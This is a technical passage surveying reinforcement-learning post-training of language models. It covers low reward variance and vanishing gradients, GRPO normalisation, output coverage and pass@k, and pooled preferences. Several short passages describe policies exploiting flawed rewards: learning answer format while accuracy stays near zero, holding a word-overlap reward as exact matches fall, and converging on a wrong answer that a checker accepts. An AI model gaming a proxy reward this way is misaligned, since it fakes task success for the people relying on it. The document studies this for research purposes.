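A language model shares its parameters between all prompts and outputs, so the tabular derivation does not apply directly. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a version that does. For any model that picks each token with a softmax,

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,J\cdot \mathrm{SD}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{2/3}$$

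where $L$ is the maximum output length and $J$ bounds how strongly the parameters affect the scores behind the token probabilities. They also showed that PPO has the same gradient as the plain objective at the start of each iteration, and a similar one for as long as the policy stays close to where the iteration began.

A direct argument gives a slightly tighter bound. The gradient is the average of $(r(x,y)-V)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and the second factor is never longer than $2LJ$, so the gradient is at most $2LJ$ times the standard deviation of the reward. The same reasoning applies to policies with continuous actions, such as those that control simulated robots. If a policy draws a single action from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the gradient for the mean action is at most the standard deviation of the reward divided by $s$. But the experiments below all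 use language models or small classifiers.

Razin and colleagues measured how often the problem occurs on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation data sets. They trained two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, with PPO and compared the results with supervised fine-tuning on reference answers. Three of the data sets had many prompts with a low average reward and a reward standard deviation near zero. These included NarrativeQA, where the model answers questions about a text, and ToTTo, where it describes a table in a sentence. The untrained model often continued the input instead of doing the task, and its continuations all earned about the same low reward.

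PPO changed the average reward less for low-spread prompts than for others. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the change in its average reward was 0.48 for PPO and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning. On ToTTo, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.16. On IMDB, a data set of film reviews where most prompts either had a good spread or already earned a high reward, the correlation was 0.72 for both methods. Across the seven data sets, PPO did worse relative to supervised fine-tuning on those with a larger share of low-spread prompts.

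These correlations could instead arise because a language model has so many possible outputs that a gradient estimated from a few samples may be inaccurate. Razin and colleagues therefore ran tests in which they could compute the gradient exactly, using two image classifiers and a small language model that rated sentence similarity on a six-point scale. They first trained each model to treat several randomly chosen labels as correct for each example. Then they gave a single correct label a reward of 1 and every other label −1. For some examples, the correct label was not among those the model had learned, so the model put nearly all its probability on labels with the same reward.

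Even with exact gradients, reward maximisation failed to reach a high reward on these low-spread examples in a reasonable time, though it had no trouble with the others. Supervised fine-tuning quickly solved both groups. Reward maximisation still failed when the low-spread examples began with a fairly high average reward. In a simplified linear model, the researchers proved that its training time grows at least as fast as $1/\mathrm{SD}^2$, where SD is the standard deviation of the reward, while that of supervised fine-tuning grows only as $\log(1/\mathrm{SD})$. Ignoring constants, a standard deviation of 0.01 gives 10,000 for reward maximisation and about 5 for supervised fine-tuning.

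These tests rule out poor sampling as the only cause. But the reward variance was low because the model gave the correct label almost no probability, so the tests do not separate the effect of low variance from that of an unsuitable starting policy.

Adjusting PPO's settings did not help either. On NarrativeQA, PPO reached an average training reward of 0.10 with default settings, at most 0.05 with learning rates 10 to 1,000 times higher, and at most 0.08 with higher sampling temperatures or a bonus for varied outputs. A round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand did far better. A higher learning rate enlarges the whole update, so prompts whose rewards vary little still contribute very little of it. Adam, the standard optimiser, doesn't correct this, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch and not the part that comes from each prompt.

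### From one gradient to training time

A small gradient at the start does not prove that training will be slow, because the gradient could grow quickly after a few steps. In their 2025 paper, Razin and colleagues showed that it cannot. When the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, which limits how quickly the gradient can grow. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the average reward on some prompt has risen by $\gamma$. Then

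$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{\min\{1-e^{-\gamma/9},\; 1-e^{-7/(3\lambda)}\}}{8L^2J^2}\cdot \frac{1}{\big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{1/3}}$$

where the average is over the training prompts and $J$ now takes its largest value up to that time. (Without a KL penalty, the second term in the minimum is 1.) The variance is that of the reward model used in training, but the reward that has to rise can be any reward at all, which is why low variance slows the true reward as well as the proxy.

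The minimum time depends only weakly on the variance. Because the exponent is −1/3, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time only tenfold. The formula also can't predict how long a real run will take, because the $8L^2$ in its constant is more than two million for outputs of up to 512 tokens. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. In principle, $J$ could grow during training and offset a low variance, although there was no sign of this in the experiments.

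The researchers obtained a stronger result for tabular policies: the time for a single prompt is at least $2(1-e^{-\gamma/2})$ divided by the standard deviation. For the three answers above, with $\gamma = 0.2$, this minimum is about 12 units under model A and 0.4 under model B. The actual times were about 360 and 3.6, so even this bound is far from tight, although it is correctly higher for model A.

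Their theorem on accuracy also concerns tabular policies. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the true reward takes arbitrarily long to rise, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it rises quickly. The accurate model ranks every output correctly but squeezes all the scores into a tiny interval. The inaccurate one gives a score of 1 to a single good output and scores close to zero to everything else, in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible outputs, its accuracy is at most 0.2%, but nearly all its mistakes are in ranking outputs that training moves the policy away from anyway. Training with the inaccurate model takes time inversely proportional to the good output's starting probability, provided the KL penalty is small enough.

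The full version of the theorem holds for almost any two accuracy values, so it does not imply that accuracy is harmful. At nearly every level of accuracy, training is fast with some reward models and slow with others.

The remaining theorem, again for tabular policies, shows that which reward model makes training faster can depend on the starting policy. Suppose there are two good outputs, and each of two reward models gives 1 to a different one of them and −1 to everything else. Some starting policies produce the first good output fairly often and the second almost never, while others do the reverse. Training with each reward model is then fast for one group of policies and arbitrarily slow for the other, even though all the policies start with the same average true reward. The slow reward model has a wide range of scores, and its variance is low only because the policy almost never produces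 the output that scores 1.

### Experiments with learned reward models

All of these reward models are artificial. To test whether variance matters for reward models fitted to data in the usual way, Razin and colleagues trained five of them for the same language model, Pythia-2.8B. A strong public reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward and labelled all the comparisons. The five differed in how many of their training prompts had on-policy answers, sampled from the starting policy, rather than answers written by other models. A sixth reward model, the tightly clustered one with perfect rankings, was the true reward multiplied by 0.001 on half the prompts. The researchers used each reward model in three RLOO runs on 8,284 further prompts.

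| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Before training, the researchers rescaled every reward model so that its scores over 5,000 sampled answers to 500 prompts had a standard deviation of 1. So the variances in the table are roughly the share of each reward model's variation that lies between answers to the same prompt. For the true reward, that share is only about a quarter. The rest is between prompts, and gives the policy no information about which answer to a prompt is better. This helps explain why training on some of the proxies at first raised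 the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward and at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. On-policy accuracy correlated with these gains at −0.76 and −0.28, respectively. The average of variance and accuracy best predicted the gain in true reward, at 0.94, which makes sense if the proxy reward has to increase and also roughly agree with the true reward. For the same true reward, more accurate reward models also typically had the benefit of leaving the policy closer to where it started.

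The correlations cover only six reward models, since the true reward served as a baseline. Variance and on-policy accuracy rank the five ordinary models identically, so both predict the order of their proxy gains perfectly. The two rankings differ only when the compressed reward model is included. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly, but much weaker evidence that variance, rather than on-policy accuracy, explains the differences between ordinary reward models. The researchers found similar patterns with a smaller Pythia model and with a different reward model as the true reward.

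A separate experiment used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest benchmark score, had the highest reward variance for every starting policy, and training with it raised the proxy reward most. However, it was too inaccurate to produce the highest true reward.

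### Does dividing by the spread solve the problem?

Razin and colleagues worked mainly with RLOO, which, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If low variance only means that the rewards are close together, that division should make it harmless, and much of the case would concern a problem that common practice has already solved.

The three-answer example shows how far this is true. If GRPO samples groups of eight, about 93% of them contain both poor and decent answers but not the best one. In a group with five poor answers and three decent ones, the normalised rewards are −0.77 for each poor answer and 1.29 for each decent one. These values are the same under models A and B, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the difference between a gap of 0.01 and a gap of 1. The decent answer's gradient entry under A rises from 0.002 to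 about 0.41, and the policy now learns to prefer decent answers as fast under A as under B.

But dividing does little for the best answer, because more than 99% of groups don't contain it, and dividing can't add information about an answer that wasn't sampled. When the best answer does appear, its normalised reward is at most 2.65, the maximum for a group of eight. Model A scored the best answer about 50 times as far above the poor answer as it scored the decent one, and the division removes most of that advantage. It increases the best answer's gradient entry about fivefold and the decent answer's about two-hundredfold.

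The decent answer's faster rise then holds back the best answer, because probabilities must add up to 1. By the time the decent answer reaches 90%, the best answer's probability has nearly doubled with A's raw scores but fallen by about a third with normalised scores. So GRPO makes model A behave much more like model B, including in failing to raise the best answer's probability early on.

Dividing also amplifies noise. Suppose the exact wording of an answer shifts its score at random, with a standard deviation of 0.01. This hardly matters under B, but under A it is as large as the gap between a poor and a decent answer, so a poor answer outscores a decent one in about 24% of pairs. About 6% of groups contain only poor answers. With raw scores these groups produce tiny updates, but after the division they push the policy towards arbitrary wording as strongly as other groups push it towards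 better answers.

Razin and colleagues discuss a related fix, multiplying all rewards by a constant. They warn that when the true gradient is tiny, its estimate may be mostly noise, and the multiplication enlarges the noise along with the gradient. Rescaling did not change their results in preliminary experiments. They suggest combining it with more samples per prompt, or training reward models to leave wider margins between the rewards of different outputs.

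The objection does apply to one of their experiments. They made the compressed reward model by shrinking all the scores on half the prompts by the same factor, and GRPO's division would undo that shrinking. They report that the theory's implications also hold for GRPO, but they ran it with the public reward models, not the compressed one. With only two samples per prompt, as in their RLOO runs, GRPO's normalised rewards would always be 1 and −1, so only the order of the scores would matter and on-policy accuracy would be the natural measure of a reward model.

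Low variance can therefore have two causes, which need different treatment. The reward model may give nearly equal scores to answers that differ in quality, in which case normalising helps as long as the score differences are larger than the noise. Or the policy's answers may all be about equally good, in which case the close scores are accurate and training can only make progress if the policy produces better answers.

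### Merged rubric scores

Low variance can also result from the way developers combine scores. Some now grade answers with a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and use the weighted average as the reward. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) proved in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* that the average has a lower variance than the separate scores if the scores have equal variances and are not perfectly correlated. With $M$ equally weighted scores, each of variance $\sigma^2$, and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two, the variance of the average is $\sigma^2\big(\rho + (1-\rho)/M\big)$. For five uncorrelated scores, this is 80% lower than the variance of each score.

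They measured the effect on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by experts. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a larger model graded them. The variance was between 0.16 and 0.20 for the five separate categories, such as accuracy and completeness, and 0.10 for the merged score. The merged score's variance is about what the formula gives for five equally weighted scores with a correlation of 0.44.

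Lan and colleagues then trained on one category at a time, switching between categories. The final scores, out of 1, were higher than with the merged reward at all four model sizes: 0.576 against 0.556 for the smallest model and 0.788 against 0.762 for the largest. The standard errors they report are inconsistent, so it's hard to tell how reliable these differences are.

They suggest the loss of variance as an explanation for the gains, but they trained with GRPO's objective, which would give the same update if merging only made the scores less spread out. The merged score could still do worse if averaging hid real differences between answers, for example when one answer is more accurate, another is more complete, and their totals tie. Concentrating on one category at a time may also help for reasons unrelated to variance.

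### Preference variance in direct preference optimisation

DPO, too, learns little from a prompt whose answers are all about equally good. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, define a prompt's preference variance as the variance of the Bradley–Terry probability $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$ over pairs of answers sampled from the policy. Each pair can come in either order, so the probability always averages one half. Its variance ranges from zero, when every probability is one half, to 0.25, when every probability is zero or one.

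They state that a prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, where the variance is calculated with DPO's own implicit reward as $r$. This can't be right at the start of training, when the implicit reward is zero for every answer. The preference variance is then zero too, but the DPO gradient on a labelled pair generally is not. Their experiments don't have this problem because they calculate preference variance with a separate reward model. A second bound relates that version of the variance to the gradient, with added error terms for the mismatch between the two rewards and for changes in the policy.

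To test the measure, Guo and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt, ranked the prompts by preference variance, and trained models on different halves of the data. With the UltraFeedback data set, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 40.9% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark when trained on the top half, 39.3% with a random half and 38.6% with the bottom half. The top half was best or tied for best in every combination of two language models and two data sets. In another test with UltraFeedback's original preference labels, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest preference variance gave a win rate of 37.0%, against 36.4% for the full data set.

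Most of these gaps are between one and three percentage points, and the results are reported without error bars. They support choosing high-variance prompts when labels are expensive. Training on the lower-variance half alone still raised the model's win rate from 24.2% to 38.6%, so those prompts are more useful than the comparison with vanishing gradients might suggest.

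## The case that the starting policy decides which rewards can be reached

If all of a policy's answers to a prompt are about equally poor, a reward model that scores them alike is correct, and there is no basis for favouring one over another in training. On this view, the main obstacle to a higher reward is low output coverage, meaning that the starting policy gives too little probability to high-reward outputs. Policy gradient changes the probabilities of outputs that the policy already samples. If good outputs are too rare to be sampled, neither a more accurate reward model nor a wider spread of scores among the bad outputs will help.

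When a program marks each output right or wrong, coverage and reward variance are closely related. A policy that succeeds with probability $s$ has a reward variance of $s(1-s)$, which is tiny when success is rare. With graded scores, reward variance can be high even when coverage is poor, for example when a reward model gives mediocre answers widely different scores and the policy almost never produces the best answer.

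### One success in a thousand

Suppose that one output in 1,000 succeeds. The chance that a group of eight contains at least one success is $1 - 0.999^8$, or about 0.8%. In the other groups, all eight rewards are zero, so the group gives no gradient. A group of 64 has a 6.2% chance of containing a success, but eight groups of eight use the same number of outputs and together have the same chance. It takes about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

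*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's record of language-model runs on one or a few GPUs, describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was far beyond the model, so every attempt failed and all attempts in each group received the same reward. The reward began to climb after Verma switched to an easier task and raised the difficulty gradually. The book does not name the model or the task and gives no figures for the repaired run, so this is more an illustration than a measurement. A flat zero also does not prove that success was impossible. If each step had sampled 64 outputs, the run would have produced about 10,000 failures, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.03%.

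A reward of zero can also result from cutting answers off too early. In Verma's first run on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of answers were cut off and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3. In another run, a model with 32 billion parameters earned no reward on about 70% of its steps on competition mathematics, and Verma nearly stopped the run. But the reward averaged 0.48 on the remaining steps, and the model was learning steadily from them.

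Training stalled even when Razin and colleagues used exact gradients, so bad luck in sampling is only part of the problem. Taking more samples makes a rare success more likely to appear, but does not give it more weight in the average update.

### Why prompts of middling difficulty teach fastest

If training needs both successes and failures, the most useful prompts should be those that the policy gets right about half the time. Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMR1*, give a theorem to this effect for policy gradient. With $J_x$ as the average reward on prompt $x$ and a small enough step size $\eta$, one update raises the average reward by at least

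$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_x(\theta^+) - J_x(\theta)\big] \;\ge\; \frac{\eta\,c}{4}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

where $\theta^+$ are the parameters after the update. For right-or-wrong rewards the variance is $s(1-s)$, which peaks at a success rate of one half.

The theorem assumes most of its conclusion, because it requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least $c$ times the variance for some positive constant $c$. In a tabular policy with one successful output in 1,000, the variance is about 0.001 and the squared length of the gradient is about one millionth, so $c$ can be no larger than about 0.001. As the success rate $s$ falls, $c$ shrinks with it, so the guaranteed gain falls roughly in proportion to $s^2$ rather than $s$. The theorem is right about which prompts are best, but it overstates the value of very hard ones.

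An explicit speed comes from Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, who analyse GRPO on a single prompt when the checker sometimes makes mistakes. Written in terms of the success rate, their equation is

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,s^2(1-s)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward and $J$ is the chance that the checker accepts a right answer minus the chance that it accepts a wrong one. With a perfect checker, $J=1$ and the right-hand side becomes $\eta\,[s(1-s)]^{3/2}$.

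| Success rate | Reward variance | Groups of eight with mixed results | Speed relative to the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 0.010 | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.090 | 57% | 22% |
| 50% | 0.250 | 99% | 100% |
| 90% | 0.090 | 57% | 22% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 7.7% | 0.8% |

With $\eta = 1$, the success rate takes 5.3 units of time to rise from 10% to 50%. It takes about 20 units if it starts at 1%, and about 63 if it starts at 0.1%. If it starts at exactly zero, it never rises. These times are too short when successes are rare, because the equation assumes infinitely large groups. With groups of eight and a success rate of 0.1%, the expected first update is about a twelfth of the size the equation gives.

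The same logic can guide the choice of prompts. Leng and colleagues, who train models to reason about pictures and text, score each prompt by $s(1-s)$ plus a measure of how varied the sampled answers are. They draw part of each batch in proportion to that score and the rest at random, and refresh the scores as the policy changes. They report faster and more stable training. But a prompt that the policy never solves scores zero on the first term, so the method mostly focuses training on answers the policy can already reach.

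### How much the starting policy has to know

Could a cleverer search find rare good outputs cheaply? Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that in general it can't. They measure coverage by the largest ratio between the probabilities an output has under the best KL-penalised policy $\pi^*$ and under the reference policy:

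$$C = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$C$ is roughly the number of outputs one must draw from the reference policy before a high reward turns up by chance. Suppose one answer has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and $\lambda = 0.1$. If the reference policy gives the good answer one time in 1,000, the best penalised policy gives it 96% of the time and $C$ is about 960. If the reference policy gives it one time in a million, the best penalised policy gives it only 2% of the time, because the KL penalty outweighs the reward. In that case, better exploration would achieve little unless the penalty were also weaker.

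Their lower bound separates two costs that are easy to confuse: how many outputs an algorithm samples, and how many of them it pays to have scored. For rewards within a range of 1, and a policy with enough adjustable features, any algorithm that finds outputs by sampling from the model must draw on the order of

$$\min\{C,\; e^{1/(2\lambda)}\}$$

of them, unless it has a constant fraction of all possible outputs scored. The proof hides a single good response. An algorithm can find it either by searching through the policy's parameters, which takes exponentially long in the number of features, or by sampling from the starting policy until the response appears.

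The number of scores need not grow with $C$. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that draws many pairs of outputs from the starting policy but requests rewards only for pairs that differ in ways the pairs already scored do not cover. It then fits a reward function and uses it to select further samples. Poor coverage therefore increases computing time but not necessarily the number of human labels, whereas in ordinary online training, which has every sampled output scored, it can increase both. However, the resulting policy may need about $C$ draws from the starting policy for every output it produces, so poor coverage still adds computation after training ends.

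These results concern policies with a fixed set of features and one adjustable weight per feature, which are much simpler than full language models. The lower bound also uses a single prompt, so it doesn't show whether training on easier, related prompts could make the hidden response more likely. Much of the argument about prolonged training depends on that possibility.

### A missing signal and a misleading one

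Low coverage leaves the policy where it started. A different failure occurs when rewards do vary, but each small improvement moves the policy towards a local optimum. Researchers call such a reward deceptive. At the local optimum, every small change lowers the reward, although a much better policy exists further away.

In the classic demonstration, *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for simulated wheeled robots in mazes and scored each robot by how close to the exit it finished. When walls block the direct way, this score favours robots that drive into a cul-de-sac near the exit over robots that start on the long way round. Their alternative, novelty search, rewarded robots for finishing where earlier robots had not, regardless of the exit. Novelty search solved the harder of two mazes in 39 of 40 runs, while evolution with the distance score solved it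 in only 3.

A maze suits novelty search because it has a limited number of places to finish, and reaching a new one usually opens up others, but a language model can produce endless new outputs that are all useless. The maze demonstration still shows that a reward can vary widely without leading the search to the goal, so measuring reward variance at the start would not have revealed the problem. The corridor whose shaping reward penalised the correct first step has the same problem.

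In language model training, deceptive rewards arise when engineers try to make up for a missing signal. If the model can't produce correct answers, a natural remedy is to add a small reward for putting the answer in the right format. Verma describes how the policy then learns the format perfectly while its accuracy stays near zero. Rewarding format only when the answer is correct removes the bad incentive, but if no answer is correct, every output scores zero again and the policy has no signal to learn from.

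Partial credit carries a similar risk. It can break ties between wrong answers by rewarding a near miss more than nonsense. But when Verma trained a search agent with a reward for word overlap between its answer and the reference answer, the reward held at 0.50 while the share of exact matches fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

For right-or-wrong rewards, the sign of $J$ in Rad and colleagues' equation distinguishes slow training from misleading training. A checker that accepts 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has $J = 0.5$. Training with it is slower than with a perfect checker but, according to the equation, reaches the same final accuracy. If $J$ is negative, training makes the policy worse. Rad and colleagues tested this by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python, and accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of $J$.

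The result assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Suppose instead that it always accepts one kind of wrong answer, which the policy gives 1% of the time, and that the policy gives the right answer 0.1% of the time. $J$ is still about 0.99, but the checker rewards both kinds of answer equally. Rad and colleagues also prove that when several kinds of answer are equally good, training ends with the one that was most likely at the start, which here is the wrong one. Poor coverage of good answers can therefore decide whether training exploits an error in the reward.

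### Remedies that test the view

If coverage is the obstacle, a little training on good outputs before reinforcement learning should have a large effect. Razin and colleagues tested this by first running a short phase of supervised fine-tuning on reference answers. On NarrativeQA, this raised the average training reward after PPO from 0.10 to 0.54. With only 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual fine-tuning steps, the final reward was still 96% of what the full phase gave.

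Supervised fine-tuning teaches the task directly, so a higher final reward doesn't show that it made reinforcement learning work better. The reward gained during the PPO phase alone is a better measure, and it was roughly 5 to 18 times larger after supervised fine-tuning than without it. The number of prompts with almost no spread in reward also fell considerably. These results fit the coverage view well, but they also fit the variance view, because giving a policy some good answers among its bad ones increases both coverage and variance.

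This remedy requires someone to write good answers. Two other approaches require less. One is to start with easier tasks, as in Verma's repair, so that the policy learns skills that help it succeed more often on harder ones. The other is to supply part of the solution. If a solution has five steps and the policy gets each right a quarter of the time, it produces a complete solution about once in 1,024 attempts. If training can start from a correct partial solution and work on one step at a time, each step takes about four attempts, or 20 in all. Foster and colleagues prove more generally that, under a further assumption about what the policy can represent, an algorithm that explores step by step depends on coverage of single steps rather than whole outputs.

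The calculation assumes there is a way to distinguish correct partial solutions from incorrect ones. A worked solution provides this, and a checker for each step may too, but a reward model trained on complete answers may not.

### Can long training go beyond the starting policy?

The strongest version of the coverage view is that reinforcement learning only makes a language model more reliable at what it could already do. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model's success rate on a problem is $s$, its chance of solving that problem at least once is $1-(1-s)^k$. With a success rate of 0.1%, that chance is 0.1% for one attempt, 23% for 256 and 64% for 1,024. Pass@k therefore measures reliability at $k=1$ and coverage at high $k$.

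Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. A model that solves each problem in 2% of attempts has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of 99%. A model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest scores 60% on both.

This is the pattern that Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with few attempts, but their starting models caught up and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a controlled run, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

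| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The fall in coverage is much smaller than the rise in reliability, and it took time to appear. Early in training, six methods changed pass@256 on the test problems by between −2.1 and +0.6 points. One method, Reinforce++, slightly improved pass@256 on all three sets of problems. So the evidence that training fails to widen coverage is stronger than the evidence that it always narrows coverage.

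Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the starting model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved all but one of those. Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k in mathematics, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Most of those problems had at least one valid solution from each model. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, did widen the range of problems the model could solve, as one would expect if training had been limited by a lack of good examples.

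*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar finding for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After training, the model solved 29 school-level mathematics problems that the starting model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token. The starting model solved all 29 when it sampled 64 answers to each. But a single sampled answer was already right 23.5% of the time, so this result provides little evidence about problems that the starting model almost never solves.

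The best evidence on the other side comes from such problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used Manufactoria-HAS, a family of programming puzzles with 742 for training and 100 for testing. The 4-billion-parameter starting model fully solved none of them in 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved all of them. The paper also cites ProRL, a project on prolonged reinforcement learning, as having extended a model's abilities on letter-based puzzles where the starting model did poorly. Longer training brought a more modest gain in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, where 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy, ignoring format, from 30.0% to 40.8%. Yue and colleagues' controlled run stopped at 450 steps, and they leave open whether much more training would change their result.

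Part of the disagreement is over the word "never". A softmax policy gives every possible output some probability, so it could in principle produce any answer. For a single puzzle, 128 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 2.3%. But if all 100 puzzles fail that many times, the average success rate is probably below 0.03%, and raising it to 100% is far more than refining an existing skill.

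That result refutes the claim that a trained model can solve only what its starting model solves in a realistic number of attempts. It is still consistent with the idea that training strengthens only what the policy samples, because the policy changes during training. Suppose a task needs two new skills, each of which the policy shows once in 30 attempts, so that both appear together once in 900. If an earlier stage makes the first skill reliable, the whole task succeeds once in 30 attempts, which is often enough for ordinary training to work. Progress at each stage depends on the coverage of the current policy, and the original policy sets the limit only when no intermediate task is within reach.

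### From checked answers to learned rewards

Most of this evidence comes from tasks where a program can check the answer. Even the supervised fine-tuning experiments used automatic metrics and ready-made classifiers, and Razin and colleagues name reward models learned from human feedback as an open question. The difference matters because learned reward models rarely give two answers the same score. If eight answers are all wrong, a checker gives them all zero and the policy doesn't change, whereas a reward model gives them slightly different scores and the policy moves towards the highest-scoring one.

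When poor coverage keeps the policy from ever sampling a good answer, a learned proxy reward may still rise for a while, because the reward model scores answers differently for length or tone. The true reward doesn't improve. Someone looking only at the two curves might conclude that the reward model is inaccurate, even though it would have ranked a good answer first if the policy had produced one.

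Simulated robots are a different case because a reward model that scores every step of a movement can reward partial progress. Training is then less likely to start with no signal, and the greater concern is a misleading signal of the kind Lehman and Stanley studied. The starting policy can matter whether the signal is missing or misleading, which is why Kim and Choi tried starting one user's training from a policy already trained for another user.

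## The case that pooled preferences leave some users unserved

Kim and Choi train policies for many users, but most developers train one policy for everybody. Users want different things, and a single policy serves some much better than others. Population coverage measures how well the best available policy serves each user. The usual explanation for uneven coverage is that developers fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons, and it learns the majority's preferences.

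### What a pooled reward model learns

Suppose 90% of users always prefer answer A to answer B, 10% always prefer B, and every user labels the pair equally often. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing A equals the share of labels favouring A, so $\sigma(r(A)-r(B)) = 0.9$ and the fitted gap is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ in favour of A. The data would be the same if every user mildly preferred A and picked it nine times out of ten, so the fitted reward can't distinguish disagreement between users from inconsistency in each user's choices.

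If a policy starts with A and B equally likely, fully maximising the KL-penalised objective leads to odds of $9^{1/\lambda}$ to 1 in favour of A. With $\lambda = 1$, the policy gives B 10% of the time, matching B's support. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it gives B 1.2% of the time, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ about three times in ten billion. Without a penalty it never gives B. Even the proportional policy serves the groups unequally, because majority users get their preferred answer nine times in ten and minority users get theirs one time in ten.

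The starting policy can strengthen or reverse this. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives a formula for two answers, corresponding to $\lambda = 1$, that multiplies each answer's starting probability by its fitted preference and then rescales the results. If the starting policy gives B 1% of the time, the trained policy gives it 0.1% of the time. If the starting policy instead gives A 1% of the time, the trained policy gives A only 8% of the time, although 90% of users prefer it.

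Pooling also mostly ignores how much people care. Suppose the majority prefers A by a reward gap of only 0.5 and the minority prefers B by a gap of 5. Adding up everyone's rewards slightly favours B, but the pooled labels still favour A 56% to 44%, because even a very strong preference can only make a user choose B every time.

With three or more answers, the one most users prefer does not always get the highest score. Suppose 60% of users rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. If users compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are about 1.5 for B, 1.2 for A and 0 for C. B scores highest even though 60% of users prefer A to either alternative. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that fitted rewards agree with pairwise majorities, but the proof assumes that a single evaluator labels each pair.

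According to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026), if one group supplies more than a threshold share of the comparisons, the pooled model ranks every outcome as that group does. In the three-answer example, the threshold is two thirds, the share at which A overtakes B. With ten outcomes, it can be as high as 90%.

They checked the result with simulated robots, in data sets where one group contributed ten times as many comparisons as the other. In one task, the majority wanted the robot to stay still and the minority wanted it to move fast, but everyone wanted it to avoid certain areas. The pooled reward model scored movements that avoided those areas above movements that entered them, as both groups wished, but it scored the majority's style of movement above the minority's.

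Pooled preferences can fail different users on different questions, so the users affected can add up to a large group. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that a user can be in the minority on formality, detail and style at once. If 20% of users hold the minority view on each of three unrelated questions, fewer than 1% hold it on all three, but 49% hold it on at least one.

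### Protecting the worst-off group

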